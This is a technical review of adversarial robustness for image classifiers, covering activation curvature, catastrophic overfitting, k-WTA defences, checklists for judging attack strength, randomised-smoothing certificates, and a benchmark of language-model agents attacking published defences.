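Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) found in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that too little curvature is also harmful. They measured curvature as the largest second derivative of the activation function and trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, all with the same adversarial training method. The table gives some of their results under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

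| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Swish with tuned curvature | 7.0 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

The two Swish rows use the same formula, x / (1 + exp(−αx)), with α = 1 and α = 14. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the results, because both versions are smooth, yet they differ by almost 7 points and the α = 1 version is worse than ReLU. The α = 14 version is close to ReLU in shape, with a narrow rounded corner instead of a kink.

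Yu and colleagues report that the best curvature is between 4 and 10 for two image datasets, two architectures and three training methods. I would not rely on that range in other settings.

Yu and colleagues did not test ImageNet. In Xie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the best activation was SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, which beat Parametric Softplus, with 2.5. Yu and colleagues also trained each setting only once. Their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which they measured on networks trained without any attack, so it explains little about the loss as a function of the input.

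*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activations and found ReLU the best, but this is weaker evidence because the paper tested them only with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A network can resist FGSM and still have almost no resistance to a multi-step attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can itself produce a rugged network, even with ordinary activations. *SORA* (2026) describes how, partway through a run, accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

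A one-dimensional example shows how a loss surface can defeat a single-step attack but not a multi-step one. Let u be the fraction of the allowed perturbation that the attacker uses, and let the loss be 8u(1 − u). At u = 0 the slope is 8, so FGSM takes the full step to u = 1, where the loss is also zero. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches u = 0.5 after two steps, where the loss is 2. Training only against FGSM uses the loss at u = 1, so it does not penalise the network for the peak at u = 0.5.

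Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. Afterwards, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack was as high as 86%, although a ten-step attack broke the network. The training attack had become ineffective, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

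Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its initial value. The worst-case loss and obscurity had risen together, leaving the optimiser almost no signal to return to the robust weights.

There is less agreement about what starts the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the inner attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients becoming concentrated. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares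 it to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger in the input. Pan attributes it to weights drifting in directions that hardly affect the training loss. These accounts may describe different parts of one process. Pan's account has a gap because the remedy it suggests, resetting the weights to their running average, fails for plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift.

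Researchers know more about how to prevent collapse than about why it happens. When Pan combined the resets with a training method that keeps the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together, none of the runs collapsed, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without resets did. The resulting networks had 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Catastrophic overfitting and the failure of k-WTA both leave a network that resists little besides its training attack, but catastrophic overfitting is easier to detect. Ten steps of PGD on held-out images expose it. The same check would have made k-WTA look robust, since it kept 51.4% accuracy under 40 steps. PGD is therefore an unreliable way to monitor the training of a rugged network, because the architecture was designed to defeat that attack.

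### The cost of training with a smoothing attack

Training a k-WTA network against a smoothing attack would take a lot of computation, though a defender of k-WTA could argue that this is the right fix because the inner attack is at fault. The table is based on eight attack steps per image, and its last column also includes the one gradient needed to update the weights.

| Inner attack | Evaluations per image | Cost relative to ordinary PGD |
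|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 8 gradients | 1 |
| 16 noisy copies per step | 128 gradients | 14 |
| 20,000 noisy copies per step | 160,000 gradients | 17,800 |
| 20,000 noisy copies, finite differences | 160,000 losses | about 5,900 |

If ordinary adversarial training took four hours, training with 16 copies would take a little over two days. On the same hardware, training with 20,000 copies would take eight years with averaged gradients, or nearly three years with finite differences, assuming a loss evaluation takes a third as long as a gradient computation.

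Training with 16 copies is computationally feasible, but 16 is probably too few. In the tests by Eustratiadis and colleagues, a ten-step attack with 16 copies left k-WTA with 33.1% accuracy, even though the network had presumably not been trained against smoothing. A network trained against that attack could learn to resist it and still fail against 20,000 copies, which would repeat the original mistake with 14 times the computation. Averaged gradients would also miss the jumps in the loss.

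An option that needs less compute is to run the real k-WTA network forwards and use a soft top-k function in the backward pass of the inner attack. This would take about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training. Xie and colleagues gained 1.5 points by doing the equivalent for ReLU, but a substitute for k-WTA would have to correct much more, and its quality is unknown.

Even a perfect smoothing attack would train the network on a somewhat different problem. The attack searches for inputs with a high *average* loss nearby, while a real attacker needs only one bad input. If the noisy copies stay within the allowed set, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the smoothed loss, because an average can't exceed its largest value, and jumps can only add to the difference. So of two networks with the same smoothed loss, the rugged one has no advantage in the worst case. Ruggedness could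 still help indirectly, for instance if k-WTA led the network to learn better features, but that would need experimental evidence.

It is unclear whether anyone has adversarially trained a rugged network using an attack that smooths the loss surface. Tramèr and colleagues and Eustratiadis and colleagues used smoothing only to attack k-WTA, not to retrain it. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) trained a related network, in which units compete in small groups and the winner is chosen partly at random, but used conventional PGD. There is some indirect evidence against ruggedness. Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of the nine CIFAR-10 defences then ranked highest on RobustBench, as examples of surfaces without obfuscation, and all nine were smooth.

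### A fair control

To test whether k-WTA improves robustness, one would train a k-WTA network and a ReLU network with the same architecture, data and computing budget, then subject each to the strongest attack available against it. Xiao and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same, but they used the same short gradient attacks on both networks. These attacks were much closer in strength to the best available attack for the ReLU network than for the k-WTA network.

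The amount of computation matters because using more of it can by itself make a network more robust. Xie and colleagues raised a ReLU network's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 39.4% by making it three times as deep. If k-WTA needs 14 times the usual computation for its inner attack, the ReLU network should get the same amount, to use for more attack steps, a larger network or whatever else helps it most.

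The training settings should also be tuned equally carefully for both networks. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites evidence that adversarial training benefits from stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, than ordinary training does. The best value could well differ between activations. Xiao and colleagues trained their k-WTA networks with the settings they used for ReLU, which may have put k-WTA at a disadvantage. Each network also needs several training runs. In a control experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the same single-step recipe collapsed in one run out of three, so comparing one run of each network could mislead.

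A third network with soft top-k activations, which keep the competition between units but have no jumps, would help to explain any gain. If it did as well as k-WTA, the benefit would come from the competition, and the rugged surface would only make the network harder to test.

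## How to judge whether an evaluation was strong enough

To compare two defences fairly, a tester needs a strong attack on each, but can't tell how strong an attack was from the accuracy it leaves. Clean accuracy is easy to measure because a few thousand random images give a good estimate, but robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation of each image, which random trials are very unlikely to find. Carlini and colleagues give the example, in their 2019 guidelines, of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

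*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reader can reject an evaluation without breaking the defence. If the attacks were too weak to find adversarial examples that exist, the reported accuracy isn't evidence of robustness.

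The checks in this table run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Step | Check | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plot a slice of the loss surface | Jumps at scales much smaller than ε, or no variation at all |
| 2 | Add steps and restarts | Accuracy is still falling when the budget runs out |
| 3 | Enlarge ε | Accuracy rises somewhere, or never reaches zero |
| 4 | Compare with gradient-free attacks | They break many images that the gradient attacks missed |
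| 5 | Add noisy copies and vary σ | Accuracy keeps falling, or depends heavily on σ |
| 6 | Combine all attacks image by image | Combined accuracy is far below that of the best single attack |

### Plotting a slice of the loss surface

Eustratiadis and colleagues plot the loss around an image x that the network classifies correctly:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the loss at x.
2. Pick any direction g₂ perpendicular to g₁.
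3. Compute the loss at x + a · sign(g₁) + b · sign(g₂) for a grid of values of a and b between −8/255 and 8/255.
4. Plot the loss as a height above each point (a, b).

Plots of the loss surface were rugged for k-WTA, the anti-adversary layer and four randomised defences, but smooth for the nine leading RobustBench defences. A strong defence therefore doesn't need a rugged surface, and a designer whose plot looks rugged should expect PGD to overestimate robust accuracy.

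The corners of the plot show perturbations larger than the limit, which is easy to miss. Where the two signs agree, a pixel value moves by a + b, which reaches 16/255 at a corner, twice the limit. Only the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 8/255, which covers half the square, lies within the allowed set.

The grid also has to be fine enough to show the plateaus in the loss. The output of k-WTA can flip within an input change of 0.001, and the plot is 0.063 wide, so four points per plateau would require about 250 points a side, or roughly 63,000 loss evaluations. A line in a single random direction requires only about 250 evaluations and can show the same plateaus.

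One slice covers two directions out of 3,072 around one image, so it helps to have a number that one can compute for many images. Pintor and colleagues use

V(x) = average of |L(xᵢ) − L(x)| / L(x), capped at 1,

over 100 random points xᵢ very close to x, and treat a value of 0.1 or more as a warning. Averaged over ten images, V was 0.41 for k-WTA, 0.02 for an undefended network and 0.0006 for an adversarially trained one. Anyone repeating the measurement has to decide what "very close" means. Their text specifies a Euclidean distance of at most 0.001, but their pseudocode moves each pixel value by up to 0.0005, which for a CIFAR-10 image typically adds up to a distance of about 0.016.

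A surface with no variation is also suspicious. V was zero for defensive distillation, which saturates the network's output probabilities during training and makes the gradient calculation break down numerically. The original attack left this network with 95% accuracy on MNIST. When Pintor and colleagues computed the gradient from the raw scores instead, accuracy fell to 1%.

### Longer attacks and larger perturbations

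Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation of an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, and found 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The loss was still improving on every image when the attack stopped, and 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0%. A tester can avoid stopping an attack too early by doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

The number of restarts also matters. If one run has a 10% chance of finding an adversarial example that exists, ten independent runs find it about 65% of the time and 50 runs find it 99.5% of the time. The runs have to start from different points, because ordinary PGD on a deterministic defence follows the same path every time it starts from the same point.

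If accuracy stops falling, that shows only that the attack being used cannot lower it further, as when accuracy under WT-PGD levelled off at about 31% on k-WTA.

Enlarging ε is useful because the tester knows in advance how far a good attack should reduce accuracy. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. With no limit on ε, the attacker can substitute a picture from another class, and accuracy should be zero. Accuracy above these levels means that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist.

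In the original evaluation of a defence based on generative models, attacks failed to reduce accuracy to 0% even with ε = 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues identified this as a warning sign that the evaluation may have been too weak.

True robust accuracy can't rise as the perturbation limit ε increases, because the attacker can still use every perturbation that the smaller limit allowed. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger ε was worse than the one at the smaller ε.

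### Comparing different kinds of attack

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, that is a sign of gradient obfuscation. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that if accuracy is high under white-box attack but only moderate under black-box attack, the defence may combine obfuscation with some real robustness.

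RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. This would flag the k-WTA network, where Square Attack left accuracy 12 points lower. But Pintor and colleagues caution that the flag won't catch every flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is itself difficult. It would have missed the anti-adversary layer's strongest result, where Square Attack and the best gradient attack both left the network with 80.7% accuracy, but perturbations made on the base model reduced it to 63.7%.

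Comparing the attacks image by image is more informative than comparing their totals. If only the gradient-free attack breaks an image, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example that exists, even if it breaks more images overall.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to treating five common characteristics of gradient obfuscation as a sufficient test. Researchers had started to count a defence as sound if it showed none of them, but the five don't cover every case. Although the paper is about randomised defences, k-WTA illustrates the same problem, since Xiao and colleagues used transfer attacks to look for one of these characteristics and didn't find it.

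For a smoothing attack, the tester should try several values of σ up to about ε and keep adding noisy copies until accuracy stops falling. There is a cheap way to judge the number of copies before running the attack. Estimate the direction twice from fresh noise and take the cosine between the two estimates. With finite differences from n pairs, in d dimensions and on a loss that is linear nearby, the cosine should be about

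1 / (1 + (d + 1)/n),

because the two estimates have independent errors and share only the true gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 0.76 with 10,000 pairs, 0.05 with 150 and 0.003 with eight. The last figure is indistinguishable from chance, since two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. A high cosine doesn't validate gradient averaging, though. Averaged gradients can agree closely with each other and still all omit the jumps.

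An image should count as robust only if it survived every attack. If one attack breaks half the images and a second breaks the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but the network's robust accuracy is zero. Results from failed tuning runs should be included too, because an adversarial example found with a badly chosen σ is still valid.

With a deterministic defence, the tester can save each successful adversarial image and confirm it later with one forward pass. The tester should also report whether pixels could take any value or only the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Rounding to those levels changes a pixel value by up to 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. A smaller change may be enough to flip k-WTA's output, so rounding can undo an adversarial example or create a new one.

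### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned the most common mistakes into six warnings that a program can compute while a gradient attack runs.

| Warning | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | V(x) is at least 0.1 | Average over noisy copies |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned an image that isn't one | Keep the best image |
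| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The first two problems can make a full attack pointless, so the tester checks for them on about ten images and fixes them before attacking the whole test set. The next three warnings come after the attack, and the tester then repeats it on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these warnings appears, the tester runs the unconstrained attack on another small sample.

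The k-WTA results on 100 images show how the warnings work together. The final attack is their smoothing attack with 2,000 copies per step.

| Attack on k-WTA | Unstable predictions | Silent success | Incomplete optimisation | Unconstrained failure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD | 10 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 4 of 10 | 67% |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy loss | 10 of 10 | none | 21% | 2 of 10 | 35% |
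| Adaptive PGD, DLR loss | 10 of 10 | none | none | 4 of 10 | 28% |
| Final attack | fixed | none | 6% | 2 of 10 | 9% |

Adaptive PGD with the DLR loss had converged on every image by this measure, but the defence's accuracy was still 28%, three times its accuracy under the final attack. A tester who checked only convergence would have accepted that figure, even though the instability warning was present before any attack began.

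The unconstrained warning is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also ran adaptive PGD on six published robust networks, and the warning triggered on all six, for between two and ten of the ten images. They call all these evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong, at least for the accuracy at 8/255. Their two attacks left the AWP network with 62% and 59% accuracy, close to the 60.5% that others had measured with the full AutoAttack. An attack can explore very large perturbations poorly and still do reasonably well at small ones.

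If no warning triggers, a stronger attack may still exist. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly, by giving it a network that they know to be vulnerable. For each test image, they build a two-class version of the defended network:

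1. Draw random points well inside the allowed set around the image, and others exactly on its boundary.
2. Run all the points through the defended network and record the values that enter its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the boundary points. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the clean image.

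Every boundary point is now an adversarial example, because it lies within ε of the image and gets a different label. If the attack can't find one, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the network is robust. As a control, the tester tries random points, about as many as the attack made queries. If random guessing succeeds, the test was too easy to show much about the attack.

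The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. The test suits k-WTA, one of the 13, because the new network keeps every k-WTA layer and therefore the jumps.

An anti-adversary layer would need more care, because its shift depends on the label the base model predicts. The tester would have to rebuild the layer around the new two-class network and check that the planted points still receive the wrong label. Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, because the planted examples may be easier to find than real ones.

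### Spending the budget in stages

The smoothing attack by Tramèr and colleagues uses 2 million evaluations per image, so it would need 20 billion for the CIFAR-10 test set. Most images don't need an attack that large. The tester can start with attacks that use few evaluations, then use the remaining evaluations on the images the network still classifies correctly. The table gives an invented but plausible example with 1,000 images, of which the network initially classifies 800 correctly. It counts a gradient as three loss evaluations.

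| Attack | Evaluations per image | Images attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts | 1,500 | 800 | 1.2 million |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 400 | 2 million |
| Smoothing, 300 copies, 100 steps | 30,000 | 200 | 6 million |
| Smoothing, 20,000 copies, 100 steps | 2 million | 100 | 200 million |

The total is about 209 million evaluations, compared with 1.6 billion for running the last attack on all 800 images. At 10,000 evaluations a second, this takes about six hours instead of 44. Stopping each attack at its first success saves more time.

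Running attacks in stages can't make the network look more robust than the strongest attack alone would, provided that the strongest attack runs on every image that the earlier attacks failed to break. This is because each image dropped early already has a confirmed adversarial example. The final accuracy is the number of images that no attack broke divided by all 1,000 images, including the 200 that the network got wrong without an attack.

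### What a small test set can support

If an attack breaks all n images in a random sample, accuracy under that attack on the full test set may still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the accuracy p at which a sample with no survivors would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n.

This gives about 3% for 100 images and 0.3% for 1,000. For ten images it is 26%. In the k-WTA tutorial for SecML-Torch, one of five images survived the smoothing attack, which is compatible with any accuracy from about 1% to 72%.

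When about half the images survive the attack, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±10 percentage points with 100 images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. These margins cover only sampling error. They don't include the error from adversarial examples that the attack missed, which testing more images doesn't reduce.

A tester with a fixed budget of 200 million evaluations can run 2 million on each of 100 images or 20,000 on each of 10,000 images. The second option has a tenth of the sampling error. But for the adversarially trained k-WTA network, the accuracy measured with the original attacks was about 50 points too high, far more than the ±10-point sampling error from using only 100 images. For a rugged defence, a stronger attack on fewer images is usually better, as long as the tester picks the images at random.

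### Certificates for a smoothed network

Even thorough attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound comes from certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a given distance changes an image's predicted label. The lower bound is the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified. If attacks leave a network with 45% accuracy and 30% of the images are correctly classified and certified, its robust accuracy is between 30% and 45%.

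Randomised smoothing can provide robustness certificates even when the original network f is full of jumps. Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019. The method replaces f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often across copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose f predicts class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half.

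If an attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The share in class A falls fastest if the boundary of A is a flat surface at right angles to δ. In that worst case the new share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. Any other shape of region with the same p keeps at least this share. Class A therefore stays above one half, and g keeps its label, as long as

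‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58. The argument uses only the share p, so the number and size of f's jumps don't matter. In practice one estimates p from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f, so a designer who certifies a smoothed k-WTA network but deploys the ordinary one has proved nothing about the deployed network. Suppose that f labels 99% of the points around every image correctly, and that the other 1% form tiny patches scattered everywhere. Then g has a certified distance of 0.58, while f has an adversarial example extremely close to every image. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the fluctuations in k-WTA create adversarial examples in a similar way.

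Deploying g is possible, but each prediction takes many forward passes. The guarantee is in Euclidean distance, and a perturbation of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.74. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, certifying that distance with 99.9% confidence would need a σ of about 0.46. The naturally trained k-WTA network's accuracy had already fallen to 50.9% at σ = 0.1. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences didn't yet match the robustness of adversarial training.

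### Automated evaluation by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because they must be adjusted to each defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could make those adjustments. An agent receives a defence's code, a working way to run it, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

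The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from published research code and 24 that other researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. The anti-adversary layer is probably in the first group, since the paper cites it and thanks Alfarra for helping to reproduce his defence.

The agent works through four tasks for each defence. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the March 2025 version, it ran 31 of the 51 real defences, made 22 differentiable, took a single gradient step on 13 and extended this to PGD on 11. Sometimes the gradient it obtained was useless for an attack. In one case it wrote a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels.

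When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the automated evaluation agent never identified the right fix. Defences with rugged loss surfaces cause this problem, so the agent was weakest at the part of evaluation that matters most for them.

In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences, up from a best of 21% of real defences in March. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences.

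It is unclear whether anyone has published scores for 2026 models. The project's public table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved much since mid-2025, so 37% probably understates what current agents can do.

An attack can succeed on this benchmark and still leave the accuracy far too high. The adversarially trained k-WTA network has 78.9% clean accuracy, so an agent would succeed by reducing accuracy to 39%. An agent's attack is therefore useful to add to the image-by-image count, but its failure to break a defence is only weak evidence of robustness.
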